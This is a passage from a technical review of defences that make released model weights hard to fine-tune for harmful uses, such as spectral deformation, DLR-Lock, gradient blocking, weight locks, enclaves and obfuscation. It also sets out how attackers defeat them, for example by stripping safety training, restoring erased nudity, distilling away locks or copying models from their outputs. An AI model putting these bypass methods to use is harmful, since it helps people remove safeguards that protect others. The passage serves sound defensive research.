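‖w_t − w*‖² ≤ (1 − σ_min/σ_max)^t · ‖w_0 − w*‖²

Here w_0 is the starting weights, w_t the weights after t steps, and w* the best weights. With a condition number of 10, each step leaves at most 90 per cent of the squared distance to w*, so 44 steps are enough to reduce it to 1 per cent. With a condition number of 1,000, each step may leave 99.9 per cent, so up to 96 per cent may remain after 44 steps, and it takes about 4,600 steps to guarantee a reduction to 1 per cent. The number of steps needed for this guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the condition number.

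The loss of a deep network isn't a simple bowl. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, therefore use bounds that depend on two quantities: β, an upper limit on the curvature, and D, the distance from the released weights to a solution. Ordinary gradient descent brings the size of the gradient below ε within

β²D² / ε² steps

If the loss is convex around the starting point, Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best possible worst-case rate for methods that use only gradients, brings the loss within ε of its minimum in

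√(2βD²/ε) − 1 steps

Raising the curvature a hundredfold multiplies the first number by 10,000 and the second by about 10. Both formulas give a number of steps that is always enough, so a larger value doesn't prove that a particular fine-tuning run will take longer. The limit on the learning rate is the more direct reason to expect a slowdown.

Neyshabur and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks end up close to the weights they started from, so pre-training makes D small. An owner who wants to slow training could try to increase D again, but Rosati and colleagues report that methods designed to do this have not worked. The owner could also look for weights in a region of poor solutions that gradient descent cannot escape. Such regions seem to be rare in deep networks and very hard to find, and an attacker can get out of them by adding noise to the training steps. The remaining option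 is to raise the curvature, although an attacker can still train from scratch however high it is.

### Immunisation by condition number

Raising the curvature everywhere would slow down permitted users as well. Zheng and colleagues try to raise the condition number for a harmful task and keep it low for a permitted one. They call this immunisation and define it for a simple case in which the backbone is a square matrix θ. It turns an input x into features xᵀθ, and the adapter trains a linear layer on those features by gradient descent, with squared error as the loss. The Hessian for the adapter's layer is then

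H(θ) = θᵀKθ, with K = XᵀX

where each row of X is one input. K records how much the inputs vary in each direction. With K_H for the harmful data and K_P for the permitted data, a backbone counts as immunised if it meets three conditions:

1. On the harmful task, training on the backbone's features is much harder than training on the raw input: cond(θᵀK_Hθ) ≫ cond(K_H).
2. On the permitted task, it is no harder than training on the raw input: cond(θᵀK_Pθ) ≤ cond(K_P).
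3. The best loss on the permitted task stays about the same.

The first condition is stricter than requiring the defence to slow the adapter down. In this simple model, training on the raw input corresponds to training from scratch, so a backbone that meets the condition is a worse starting point than no backbone, at least for gradient descent.

For example, suppose a backbone has two features. The permitted inputs vary most in the first, so K_P has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and the harmful inputs vary most in the second, so K_H has 1 and 4. Both condition numbers are 4. If the owner halves the first feature, the permitted Hessian has 1 and 1 on its diagonal and the harmful one has ¼ and 4. The condition number drops to 1 for the permitted task and rises to 16 for the harmful one.

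If the harmful inputs also vary most in the first feature, halving it makes both tasks easier and doubling it makes both harder. Zheng and colleagues note that no backbone can achieve both aims when the principal directions of the two datasets line up in the same order. The labels don't appear in the Hessian, so in this linear setting an owner can't use the method to block one use of a set of pictures and allow another. For example, it can't block sorting faces by race while allowing the same faces to be sorted by expression.

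To find an immunised backbone, Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to the ordinary loss on the permitted task. Written in terms of the singular values σ of each Hessian, they are

R_well = ½(σ_max² − average of σ²), for the permitted task

R_ill = 2 / (average of σ² − σ_min²), for the harmful task

R_well is zero when all the singular values are equal. R_ill shrinks as the smallest singular value falls further below the average. A small enough step on either penalty alone, suitably scaled, provably moves the condition number in the intended direction. The proof doesn't cover steps that combine both penalties with the ordinary loss, so the balance between these terms has to be found by tuning.

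They tested linear backbones on housing data and on MNIST digits. The housing test used 79 facts about each house as inputs, with predicting plot size as the permitted task and predicting sale price as the "harmful" one. The MNIST test used all 90 ordered pairs of digits, with recognising one digit as the permitted task and recognising the other as the harmful one.

They then applied the method to two networks pre-trained on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The harmful tasks were Stanford Cars and Country211, which involves predicting the country where a photograph was taken. They changed only the last two convolutional blocks of the ResNet and the last block of the transformer. The table shows the factors by which the condition numbers changed.

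| Backbone and harmful task | Compared with | Harmful task | Permitted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, house prices | Raw input | 18.9 | 0.05 |
| Linear, digit pairs | Raw input | 6.3 | 0.15 |
| ResNet-18, Cars | Original backbone | 2.4 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-18, Country211 | Original backbone | 3.3 | 0.40 |
| Vision transformer, Cars | Original backbone | 7.9 | 0.32 |
| Vision transformer, Country211 | Original backbone | 20.9 | 0.70 |

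The linear results match the definition well. In the house-price test, the harmful task became about 19 times worse conditioned than with the raw input, and the permitted task about 19 times better. Zheng and colleagues also tried IMMA, Zheng and Yeh's 2024 method for protecting text-to-image models. Like SOPHON, it trains the released weights against simulated fine-tuning. On the house data, IMMA raised the condition number sevenfold for the harmful task, but also 3.5-fold for the permitted one.

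Their summary score divides the change for the harmful task by the change for the permitted one, which can make a weak defence look strong. A simpler method that directly optimised the two condition numbers scored 93 on the house data, although it made the harmful task only 1.5 times worse. Nearly all of its score came from making the permitted task easier. An owner worried about misuse should look at the harmful task's figure on its own.

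For the deep networks, Zheng and colleagues instead compare the immunised backbone with the original one, so the results show how much the defence slows adaptation but not whether the immunised backbone is still better than no backbone. The condition numbers are also rough estimates, averaged over 20 samples of 100 images. When the researchers trained a linear layer for Stanford Cars, accuracy did rise more slowly with their immunised backbones than with those from the other methods.

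If the number of steps grows in proportion to the condition number, training a linear layer for Cars takes about 2.4 times as many steps after immunisation with the ResNet and 8 times as many with the transformer. Kornblith and colleagues found that fine-tuning a different ImageNet network on Cars took about a tenth as many steps as training from scratch. So even if the slowdown carried over to full fine-tuning, fine-tuning an immunised model might still take fewer steps than training from scratch. Zheng and colleagues tested only linear layers on frozen features, and they acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover deep networks. Training all the layers also changes the features, and therefore the condition number.

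A high condition number also hinders only gradient descent. For a linear layer with squared error, software can calculate the best solution without taking any gradient steps.

Immunisation lowered the ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet, the permitted task, from 68.2 to 62.4 per cent when Cars was the harmful task and to 65.0 per cent when Country211 was. The transformer's accuracy rose from 81.8 per cent to 82.8 with Cars and 83.2 with Country211, perhaps because immunisation included more training on ImageNet.

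### Raising curvature without changing the outputs

Rosati and colleagues give up on separating harmful from permitted tasks and slow down all fine-tuning. Their method, spectral deformation, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. It takes a weight matrix W, splits it into its singular values and directions (W = UΣVᵀ), and multiplies the largest few singular values by a large number α. An extra layer placed directly after the enlarged matrix W′ then shrinks the same directions by the same amount:

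C · W′ = W, with C = UΣΣ̃⁻¹Uᵀ and W′ = UΣ̃Vᵀ

Σ̃ contains the enlarged singular values. At inference, the network gives the same outputs as before, apart from rounding. During training, however, W′ magnifies every small change to C. If α is 10,000, a change of 0.0001 in one of the shrunken directions can affect the output as much as a change of 1 would have without the deformation.

Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the Hessian's largest singular value. In a three-layer network, the block of the Hessian that links the first and third layers contains the second layer's weights as a factor. Enlarging those weights therefore raises the curvature, unless the enlarged directions are orthogonal to those the neighbouring factors use. This is one reason to enlarge several singular values in several layers.

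Anyone fine-tuning the model has to lower the learning rate to prevent divergence. The other layers normally use the same rate, so their weights barely change. Many language models stop learning when the rate falls below about one millionth. The owner can therefore choose α so that any rate high enough for the model to learn also makes training diverge.

Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each weight separately, weaken this effect. Sakamoto and colleagues showed this with a small problem in which the product of two matrices had to match a given target. When they made one matrix 100 times larger and the other 100 times smaller, plain gradient descent diverged at two of three learning rates and got stuck at the third, while Adam converged at all three, though more slowly than before. A defence against Adam therefore needs a much larger multiplier. Rosati and colleagues ran most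 of their attacks with AdamW, a variant of Adam, and used multipliers from 1,000 to a billion.

If the multiplier α is too small, the defence can speed up the attack. In a test on a language model with 20 billion weights, an attacker using LoRA needed 580 steps to reach the target score on the undefended model. With α = 1,000, the runs ended after 16 steps on average with a mean score above the target, although at least one of the three runs also damaged the model's general language ability. With α = 10,000, every run diverged. An owner who tests only the model's outputs would not be able to tell these two settings apart.

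The best-known result for this method concerns images. Rosati and colleagues took Stable Diffusion v1.4 and a version of it from which an earlier method had erased nudity. They fine-tuned the erased version with LoRA to bring nudity back, with and without a defence, and counted instances of nudity in 205 generated pictures, allowing several per picture.

| Model | Nudity count | Pictures with nudity | Reduction in count |
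|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 346 | 205 | – |
| Nudity erased, no attack | 59 | 32 | 82.9% |
| Nudity erased, then attacked | 311 | 119 | 10.1% |
| IMMA, then attacked | 128 | 62 | 63.1% |
| Spectral deformation, then attacked | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Spectral deformation reduced the count by 100 per cent relative to the original model. IMMA reduced it by 63 per cent, with wide variation between runs.

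The erased model had a nudity count of 59 before the attack and zero after it, so the attack reduced the nudity it produced. Fine-tuning most likely diverged and left a generator that no longer made normal pictures. Rosati and colleagues count such a collapse as a success for the defence, which is fair, since the attacker ends up with nothing useful. But the attacker still has the released weights and can try again.

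In another test, the attacker tried to restore Van Gogh's style to a model from which it had been erased. The style came back within 10 epochs on both the unprotected model and the one protected by IMMA. With spectral deformation, the pictures still looked little like Van Gogh's after 50 epochs.

The defence took less than 15 seconds to deform ten layers of the 20-billion-weight model, and it changed scores on general language tests by at most one percentage point, even with α at a billion. Three optimisers that take account of curvature also failed to overcome it. Muon, the most successful of them, failed once α reached 100,000.

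An informed attacker can still restore the original training speed, using resources that grow only linearly with the size of the model. Rosati and colleagues therefore see such methods as protection against accidents, such as a customer unintentionally removing a model's safety training, rather than as security against determined attackers. Even for this purpose, spectral deformation has a serious drawback for a backbone, because it also blocks fine-tuning on harmless data.

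### Making each training step more expensive

If an owner rewrites the weights by a known formula, anyone who knows the formula can look for its traces. The owner might instead train the model to have high curvature, so that no simple formula describes the change. Sakamoto and colleagues tried this on a small scale, with a two-layer network on MNIST. They rewarded high curvature and penalised any change in the outputs, using three learning rates and 29 balances between the reward and the penalty. No run found weights with much higher curvature and the same outputs, although such weights exist. The owner faces the same difficulty as the attacker, because the owner has to use gradient descent to find weights on which gradient descent works badly.

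Their own method, DLR-Lock, exploits a difference between running a network and training it. Software runs a network one layer at a time and can discard each layer's values once it has computed the next. Training also requires a pass back through the layers to compute the gradient. The gradient for a layer's weights depends on the values that went into that layer, so training must either store those values or recompute them.

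DLR-Lock increases the number of values that training needs. A transformer language model alternates between attention, which combines information from different words, and feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately. Sakamoto and colleagues replaced each feed-forward block with a long chain of thin layers:

h_{i+1} = h_i + a_i · U_i · s(V_i · norm(h_i))

The vector h_i has d numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). V_i compresses these to r numbers, where r is much smaller than d. The nonlinear function s then transforms them, U_i expands them back to d numbers, and a_i is a learned scale. Each thin layer has about 2dr weights, so a chain of many layers needs no more weights than the block it replaces. In a model with 0.6 billion weights, r was 32 and 28 chains of 141 layers each replaced 28 large blocks, for a total of almost 4,000 thin layers.

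During full fine-tuning, each thin layer adds roughly 3d stored numbers per token. The memory for these values, relative to the original block, grows roughly in proportion to d/r. Freezing the chains doesn't avoid this, because the gradient still passes through the normalisation step, "norm", and calculating that step's effect on the gradient requires all d inputs.

The owner creates the locked model in two rounds of training. In the first, each chain learns to reproduce the outputs of the block it replaces. In the second, the owner trains all the chains together so that the locked model's predictions match the original's. This takes about 50 times as much computation as one of the fine-tuning runs in the experiments, but the owner has to do it only once.

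Sakamoto and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and locked versions of Qwen3-0.6B, an open language model, on Wikipedia articles at four learning rates. The locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best loss as the original did to reach the same loss. It never reached the original's best loss, and its training diverged at the highest learning rate.

The locked model also ran out of memory unless the adapter recomputed some intermediate values, which added a third to the computation for each token. Together, the two effects mean that fine-tuning the locked model takes at least 6.4 times as many arithmetic operations. It took 109 times as much GPU time, but the code had not been optimised for the chains. The actual slowdown for an attacker probably lies between these two figures. For a model with 1.7 billion weights, the corresponding factors were 10 for tokens, 13.3 for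 arithmetic operations and 189 for GPU time.

These figures are for one kind of text, but Sakamoto and colleagues also trained their own models in three sizes, locked them, and fine-tuned them on other material. The table shows how many times as many tokens the locked model needed to reach its best loss. For film reviews, it compares the training steps needed to classify reviews as positive or negative with 90 per cent accuracy.

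| Fine-tuning data | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Instructions and answers | 5.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Unsafe answers | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Computer code | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Film reviews | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The film-review task is the closest to image classification, the usual use of an image backbone. The locked models needed practically no extra steps on it, although each step took longer and the total time rose 15- to 29-fold. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the features already separated positive from negative reviews, so fine-tuning had to change little beyond the output layer. If so, DLR-Lock might not add many steps to image classification either when the backbone's features already suit the task.

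The long chains also don't seem to cause the need for extra tokens. The team locked the 1.7-billion-weight model with chains of different lengths, from 142 layers down to a single one, and all the versions needed similar numbers of tokens and levelled off at about the same loss. Longer chains only made each step slower. The 4.8-fold figure is evidence that replacing the blocks makes a model harder to fine-tune, probably more because of the mismatch between old and new blocks than because of stored values. The slowdown per step comes from the difference between running and training a model, and part of it depends on how well an attacker can optimise the code.

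Fine-tuning the locked model with LoRA on the attention layers didn't remove the obstacle. On Qwen3-0.6B it reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 2.50 for full fine-tuning of the locked model and 2.34 for the original. An attacker could instead use distillation to turn the chains back into ordinary blocks. This took slightly more compute than locking the model, and the recovered model was still improving when the runs stopped. Distillation is worthwhile only if the recovered model serves many tasks or attackers.

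DLR-Lock changes the released model more than spectral deformation does. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it lowered the score of the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 from 40.3 to 36.8 per cent and that of the 8-billion-weight version from 73.0 to 58.1 per cent. Sakamoto and colleagues expect longer distillation to narrow the gap, and it did restore the smaller model's performance on Wikipedia text. Even with specially written code, the locked 8-billion-weight model took 1.2 to 2.4 times as long to process a prompt, depending on the prompt's length.

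All of this evidence comes from language models. Vision transformers also have feed-forward blocks, so an owner could probably lock them the same way, but these experiments don't show how much that would slow down unauthorised fine-tuning. The lock also slows fine-tuning for permitted users as much as for attackers. That may be acceptable for a model that most customers run without fine-tuning, but it removes much of the reason for releasing a backbone.

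### Blocking gradients from harmful examples

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (*Gradient Immunity*, 2026) try to avoid disrupting permitted users' fine-tuning by blocking only the gradients from harmful examples. They add a fixed component after a language model's last transformer layer, which barely changes the model's answers. During fine-tuning, the component compares each training example's features with those of about 100 harmful examples collected by the model's owner. If the features are similar enough, it sets that example's gradient to zero, so the example can't change any earlier layer.

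In six tests with two models and three sets of harmful requests, fine-tuning with the component in place didn't raise the rate of harmful answers above its original 1 to 7 per cent. Without a defence, the rate rose to between 22 and 78 per cent. On the hardest set, the component also blocked 21 per cent of harmless examples for one model and 31 per cent for the other.

This success follows almost directly from the assumptions. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't remove or bypass the component, and the owner already had the attacker's harmful examples when setting the threshold. The owner can't enforce the first assumption once the weights are fully released. The experiments also concern a model's refusals and include no comparison with training from scratch, so they provide little evidence about whether the method could remove the advantage that a pre-trained backbone gives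 on a new task.

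## Keeping weights secret when attackers have other pre-trained models

Spectral deformation and DLR-Lock produce models that anyone can run but that are slow to fine-tune. An owner can instead withhold something the model needs to work, such as a key or some of the weights. Someone who copies the file then can't run the model, but may still be able to fine-tune it. How well each of these locks protects the model depends on how much of the head start from pre-training remains in the locked weights. It also depends on what else the attacker can download, because many private models started as public ones.

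### Training on scrambled pictures

MaungMaung and Kiya's classifiers need a key because they were trained on images scrambled block by block. One version shuffles the pixel values within each block, another inverts about half of them, and a third encrypts about half.

To test whether a thief could reuse such a network for a new task, they took networks trained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 for 25 epochs without the key. The table gives the accuracies.

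| Scrambling | Only last layer trained (%) | All layers trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 90.6 |
| Shuffling | 44.1 | 83.5 |
| Inversion | 36.7 | 83.5 |
| Encryption | 52.3 | 86.2 |
| Shuffling and inversion | 37.7 | 82.4 |
| Shuffling and encryption | 37.0 | 79.7 |
| All three | 26.5 | 71.1 |

When an unauthorised user trained all layers, a single kind of scrambling lowered their accuracy by only 4 to 7 points. Using all three kinds lowered it by almost 20, but also reduced rightful users' accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 68.2 per cent, compared with 77.7 for an unprotected network.

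MaungMaung and Kiya didn't train a network from scratch for the same 25 epochs, so these losses don't show how much head start remained. There may have been no head start for the protection to remove. Their unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier, which has the same architecture and apparently started from random weights, reached 95.5 per cent accuracy in 200 epochs, and Jordan's much smaller network reached 94 per cent in about ten. Someone with the whole CIFAR-10 training set would do better to train from scratch than to start from even the unprotected CIFAR-100 network.

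A pre-trained backbone should help an attacker more when they have few images. MaungMaung and Kiya tested a related case by retraining locked CIFAR-10 classifiers on part of the CIFAR-10 training set with a made-up key. Accuracy was between 41 and 55 per cent with 1,000 images and between 83 and 87 per cent with 10,000. Again, they report no comparison with training from random weights on the same images.

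### Encrypting or reordering the weights

An owner can also lock a network after training it. Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, encrypt every weight separately:

w′ = S(w ⊕ k)

Here w is the weight in binary form and k is a key for that weight, which the software derives from one master key. The operation ⊕ flips the bits of w wherever k has a 1, and S is a fixed substitution table from AES, a standard encryption method. The software has to reverse these steps for every query, which noticeably slowed the largest of the three small networks.

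They then fine-tuned the locked networks on 10 per cent of the original training data, and accuracy never rose above random guessing. They cite results for HPNN, an earlier scheme that ties the key to the hardware. Fine-tuning HPNN-locked networks on the same share of the data had brought accuracy to 78.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 82.4 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

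Neither scheme comes with a result for training from scratch, so it is unclear how much the protected weights contributed to the 78.5 per cent, if at all. This matters less for Deep-Lock, because its encrypted weights still perform at chance after fine-tuning and so give a thief no head start. But that protection only works against people without the key, and a licensed user who can extract the master key can decrypt the weights and fine-tune them for any task.

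Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, lock a transformer by changing the order of its weights. The vision transformer in their tests describes each patch of a picture by 768 numbers. The owner chooses a secret order for these numbers, written as a permutation matrix P, and rearranges the main weight matrices W to match:

W′ = P⁻¹WP

A user with the key puts the numbers into the secret order before they enter the backbone and restores the original order afterwards, which leaves the results unchanged. Without the key, accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to about 10 per cent.

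Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 reached 97.9 per cent with the key and 78.0 without it. When fine-tuned to classify film reviews, BERT reached 93.7 per cent with the key and 77.3 without it, while GPT-2 reached 93.7 and 86.2. Xu and colleagues also trained the vision transformer from scratch and compared the loss curves. The curve for fine-tuning without the key lay between those for authorised fine-tuning and training from scratch, even when they trained until the authorised model had stopped improving.

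This is probably because the permutation leaves the backbone intact. Its layers still fit together, because the owner rearranged them all in the same way. Only the connections to the input layer and the head are wrong. Fine-tuning without the key is hindered by having to repair those connections, but unlike training from scratch, it can reuse much of what the backbone learned.

Xu and colleagues call training from scratch the unauthorised user's worst case. In their test, it would still give quite good results to anyone who can choose another architecture. An unauthorised user with the full CIFAR-10 training set can reach 94 per cent accuracy with Jordan's network, so the lock lowers their accuracy by about 4 points rather than 20.

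### Locks that survive an update

Owners often fine-tune a model after locking it, which can break locks that use keys of this kind. The early experiments didn't cover this problem. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses it with a method called ADALOC, in which the key is a small part of the network itself, by default the 5 per cent of filters or neurons with the largest weights. The owner sets these to zero in the distributed copy and gives the true values only to authorised users. For later updates, the owner retrains only the key weights, so the rest of the network never changes and users need only a new key.

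On CIFAR-100, an updated ADALOC model without its key had 1.02 per cent accuracy, about the same as random guessing among 100 classes. With earlier key-based methods, accuracy without the key reached 87.01 per cent.

These figures are for running the model without the key, but someone fine-tuning it starts from the roughly 95 per cent of the network that remains readable. They only need working values for the missing weights, not the original values, which Wang and colleagues suggest could take a supercomputer millions of years to reconstruct.

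*LoREnc* (2026) describes a similar lock for large models that customers adapt with LoRA. The owner secures part of the backbone's weights without retraining, and authorised adapters restore the intended behaviour. The stated aim is practical resistance to weight-recovery methods and "limited" fine-tuning, not cryptographic security. The protection therefore depends on how much fine-tuning the attacker can do.

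### Hiding part of a model in an enclave

A key is no use if a thief can read it, or the unlocked weights, from the device's memory. Some processors guard against this with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, an isolated area whose contents even the operating system can't read. The firm with the parking cameras could keep its classifier in an enclave, so that a competitor who bought a camera would see only the classifier's outputs.

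Most enclaves have little memory and no access to a fast graphics processor. Running a whole network inside one can make it up to 50 times slower, according to *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Nvidia's H100 has a protected mode, but in June 2024 an H100 cost about $30,000, over 15 times as much as a good consumer card. Newer hardware from Nvidia and Arm is beginning to make it possible to protect entire large models, according to *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), but this won't help much with cheap cameras or phones for a while.

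Many researchers have therefore proposed partial shielding, which keeps only some layers or weights in the enclave and runs the rest on an ordinary graphics processor. They hope the exposed part is of little use without the hidden part. Li and colleagues tested this against an attacker who also has a public pre-trained model.

They built one example of each of five designs and tested each example on five convolutional networks and four datasets, for 20 tests per design. The owner had fine-tuned each network from a public model. The attacker took a public model with the same architecture, inserted any weights the device exposed, and fine-tuned the result on pictures labelled by the protected model. The attacker made fewer of these queries than 1 per cent of the number of training examples. The table compares the accuracy of the attacker's copy with the accuracy the same attacker achieved when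 the enclave hid everything.

| What the enclave hides | Accuracy of the copy, relative to full shielding |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| The largest 1% of weights | 3.85 |
| The first four layers | 4.10 |
| A random 20% of layers | 4.20 |
| The last layer | 4.27 |
| The non-linear steps, with the other layers disguised | 4.56 |
| Nothing | 4.57 |

On average, partial shielding protected these models little better than no shielding. The ratios depend heavily on the baseline, because the copies scored only 11 to 24 per cent on CIFAR-10 against full shielding. But the accuracies support the same conclusion: for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the copies reached 88 to 94 per cent against the five designs and 96 per cent with no protection.

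A few defences worked in individual cases. For example, hiding the largest weights limited the copy of a ResNet-34 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-10, but the same defence let the copy reach 75 per cent on CIFAR-100. ADALOC hides more weights but also chooses the largest, so an owner should test it against an attacker who has a public model before relying on it.

Hiding more of the network helps, but Li and colleagues found no way to tell in advance how much is enough. They enlarged the hidden part until the attacker's copy was no better than under full shielding. By then it contained 82 to 97 per cent of the computation on average, depending on the design, so partial shielding saved very little time. For an AlexNet with its last layers hidden, 39 per cent was enough on two datasets, but the other two required 100 per cent.

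### A public backbone with small private parts

Li and colleagues attribute the problem to owners fine-tuning the whole network on private data before deciding which parts to hide. By then, training has changed every layer, so every exposed layer reveals something about the private task. The attacker can replace the hidden parts with the matching parts of the public model, which should work well because fine-tuned weights tend to stay close to their pre-trained values.

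TEESlice splits the network before training. The owner uses a public model as the backbone and leaves its weights unchanged, then adds small private modules, called slices, which take the output of one backbone layer and feed into a later one. The owner trains only the slices on the private data. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it feeds.

The owner starts with many slices, each with an importance score learned during training. The owner then repeatedly removes the least important slices and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1 per cent of an ordinary fine-tuned network's. On the device, the slices and the backbone's non-linear steps run in the enclave, while the graphics processor handles the backbone's large matrix multiplications. The enclave encrypts the features it sends out and checks the results that come back.

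This put 3.4 per cent of the computation in the enclave on average. The attacker's copies were 1.32 times as accurate as under full shielding. Li and colleagues treat the two levels of protection as equivalent, which slightly overstates the protection, since the copies were clearly more accurate on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Still, no copy exceeded 53 per cent accuracy on any dataset, and the only copies above 40 per cent were on UTKFace, a set of face pictures on which copies of the fully shielded models also scored 45 to 49 per cent.

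TEESlice works because the weights it exposes are ones the attacker could have downloaded anyway, so it can't protect a backbone that is itself the secret. An owner who has spent heavily on pre-training a better backbone than the public ones would have to expose it or put all of it in the enclave. TEESlice also doesn't make it harder to build a forbidden application, since someone building one can fine-tune the public backbone directly. They don't have to start from random weights, so even a perfect lock on the protected model would hinder them less.

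### Disguising the exposed weights

Another line of work disguises the private weights before exposing them. Suppose the graphics processor has to multiply features X by weights W. The enclave can add a random matrix R to the weights, let the processor compute X(W + R), and then subtract XR to get XW. If every entry of R is random, the disguise hides W very well. But calculating XR takes the enclave as much work as calculating XW, so a useful disguise has to take less computation to remove.

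Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that the weight disguises in seven published schemes, three of them from 2025, are all special cases of one formula:

W̃ = (W + S + L)DΠ

S is a matrix with few non-zero entries, L is a low-rank matrix (one built from a few columns and rows), D rescales the columns, and Π reorders them. Someone who knows the secret can undo each of these with little computation. But none of them mixes the columns of W, S changes only a few entries, and L affects only a few directions. So the direction of each column changes little, and the column still resembles the corresponding one in the public model that the owner fine-tuned.

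Zhou and colleagues used this resemblance to make accurate copies of models protected by the earlier schemes, with at most 1 per cent as much labelled data as the original training set. Xu and colleagues' permuted transformers also rely on reordering, so they probably have the same weakness when the locked model comes from a public one.

The proposed repair adds operations that mix columns and rows. In tests on four models, including a vision transformer, it lowered the copies' accuracy, on average, to the level achieved by an attacker who sees only the model's answers. Zhou and colleagues tested it only against their existing attack, not one adapted to the new disguise, and they don't claim it is secure in general. Several of the schemes they broke had also passed their designers' own tests.

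### Copying a model from its answers

Even an enclave that hides every weight must return the model's outputs. An attacker can collect the outputs for many images and train a copy on them. This should take fewer outputs if the attacker starts with a better pre-trained backbone.

*Examining the Threat Landscape* (Raj, Varma and Arora, 2024) tested whether the owner's choice of backbone matters too. The owners' classifiers used either ResNets pre-trained on ImageNet or vision transformers pre-trained on a larger version of it with 14 million pictures. The attacker submitted 5,000 ImageNet pictures to the owner's classifier, recorded the top answer for each, and used these to train only the last layer of a large public vision transformer, ViT-L/16. The paper measured success by agreement, the share of test pictures on which the copy and the original gave the same answer.

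When the owners had also trained only the last layer, the agreement was as follows:

| Owner's task | ResNet-18 original (%) | ViT-L/16 original (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.2 | 94.3 |
| Indoor scenes (67 classes) | 40.2 | 60.5 |
| Caltech-256 objects | 46.2 | 62.9 |

Raj and colleagues explain the difference by the features that the owner and the attacker share. If both start from the same strong backbone, only the last layer is private, and the attacker has little left to learn because the backbone already separates the classes.

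The attacker's copy of the ResNet-18 classifier was more accurate than the original, with 83.0 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right compared with 80.7 per cent. The two disagreed often partly because the original made so many mistakes, so their disagreement isn't evidence that a weaker backbone protects the owner.

Most of the difference on CIFAR-10 also disappeared when the owners fine-tuned all layers. Agreement was then 91 to 94 per cent for four ResNets and about the same for two smaller vision transformers. On indoor scenes, the transformers remained easier to copy, with 54 to 56 per cent agreement compared with 41 to 49 per cent for the ResNets. Raj and colleagues didn't include a fully fine-tuned ViT-L/16.

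In Li and colleagues' full-shielding baseline, the attacker saw only answers and got at most 24 per cent on CIFAR-10, while Raj and colleagues' copy of the ViT-L/16 classifier reached 94.5 per cent. Raj and colleagues' attacker had at least ten times as many answers and a much stronger backbone. Hiding all the weights therefore guarantees no particular level of protection unless the owner also limits the number of queries, and that limit has to take account of the best backbone the attacker can download. Copying was much less complete on the harder tasks, however. For indoor scenes, the copy of the ViT-L/16 classifier was right 59.0 per cent of the time, compared with 87.4 per cent for the original.

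## Testing whether a defence removes the head start

Two groups fine-tuned models with the same two defences and got opposite results. In Deng and colleagues' tests, SOPHON withstood fine-tuning but plain non-transferable learning failed. Hong and colleagues then compared five defences in their benchmark, NTLBench. SOPHON gave the least protection, and plain non-transferable learning ranked second.

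### Opposite results for the same defences

The table gives restricted accuracy before fine-tuning and after the most successful of the ordinary fine-tuning methods that each group tried.

| | SOPHON's own evaluation | NTLBench |
|---|---|---|
| Network | CAFormer | VGG-13 without batch normalisation |
| Owner's data and restricted data | ImageNette and CIFAR-10 | CIFAR and STL |
| Classes in the two datasets | Different | Nearly the same |
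| Adapter's pictures | Half of the training set | A tenth of the training set |
| Length of fine-tuning | 20 epochs | Up to 50 epochs |
| SOPHON (%) | 10.0 → 15.2 | 24.8 → 72.9 |
| Plain non-transferable learning (%) | 10.3 → 86.7 | 9.9 → 37.8 |

More training can't explain why SOPHON failed in NTLBench. NTLBench used a tenth of the CIFAR training pictures, which is at most about 4,800. Its 50 epochs therefore covered no more than 240,000 pictures, counting repeats, while Deng's team used a million. The small number of pictures doesn't seem to be the reason either, because SOPHON also held when Deng's team restricted STL and the adapter had only 2,500. The network is a possible cause, but a VGG defended with SOPHON reached only 18.0 per cent in the team's tests.

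The shared classes seem a more likely cause. In NTLBench, the defended model has to recognise aeroplanes and dogs in one dataset while staying unable to learn them in the other. Every training step that maintains its accuracy on the first dataset probably also maintains features that the adapter needs for the second.

The SOPHON model in NTLBench also performed poorly before any attack. Its accuracy on the owner's data was 69.5 per cent, compared with 88.2 for an ordinary network, and its accuracy on the restricted data was still well above chance. Fine-tuning it on a tenth of the owner's pictures raised its accuracy on the owner's data to 83.4 per cent, so the defence training had probably stopped too early or used unsuitable settings. On digit datasets, Hong's team got 95.2 per cent on the owner's data and 9.9 on the restricted data with SOPHON, so their implementation can work, but they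 ran all the attacks on CIFAR and STL.

Their search for settings may have made this worse. For each defence they tried five values around the original one and kept the value with the highest score on

(own accuracy + 100 − restricted accuracy) / 2

before any fine-tuning. Plain non-transferable learning trains for almost exactly this score. SOPHON trains for poor accuracy after fine-tuning, and the search may have passed over settings that would have resisted better.

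The adapter's optimiser could be another reason. Deng and colleagues' own SOPHON model reached 75.6 per cent after 50 epochs with Adam, which is close to the NTLBench result.

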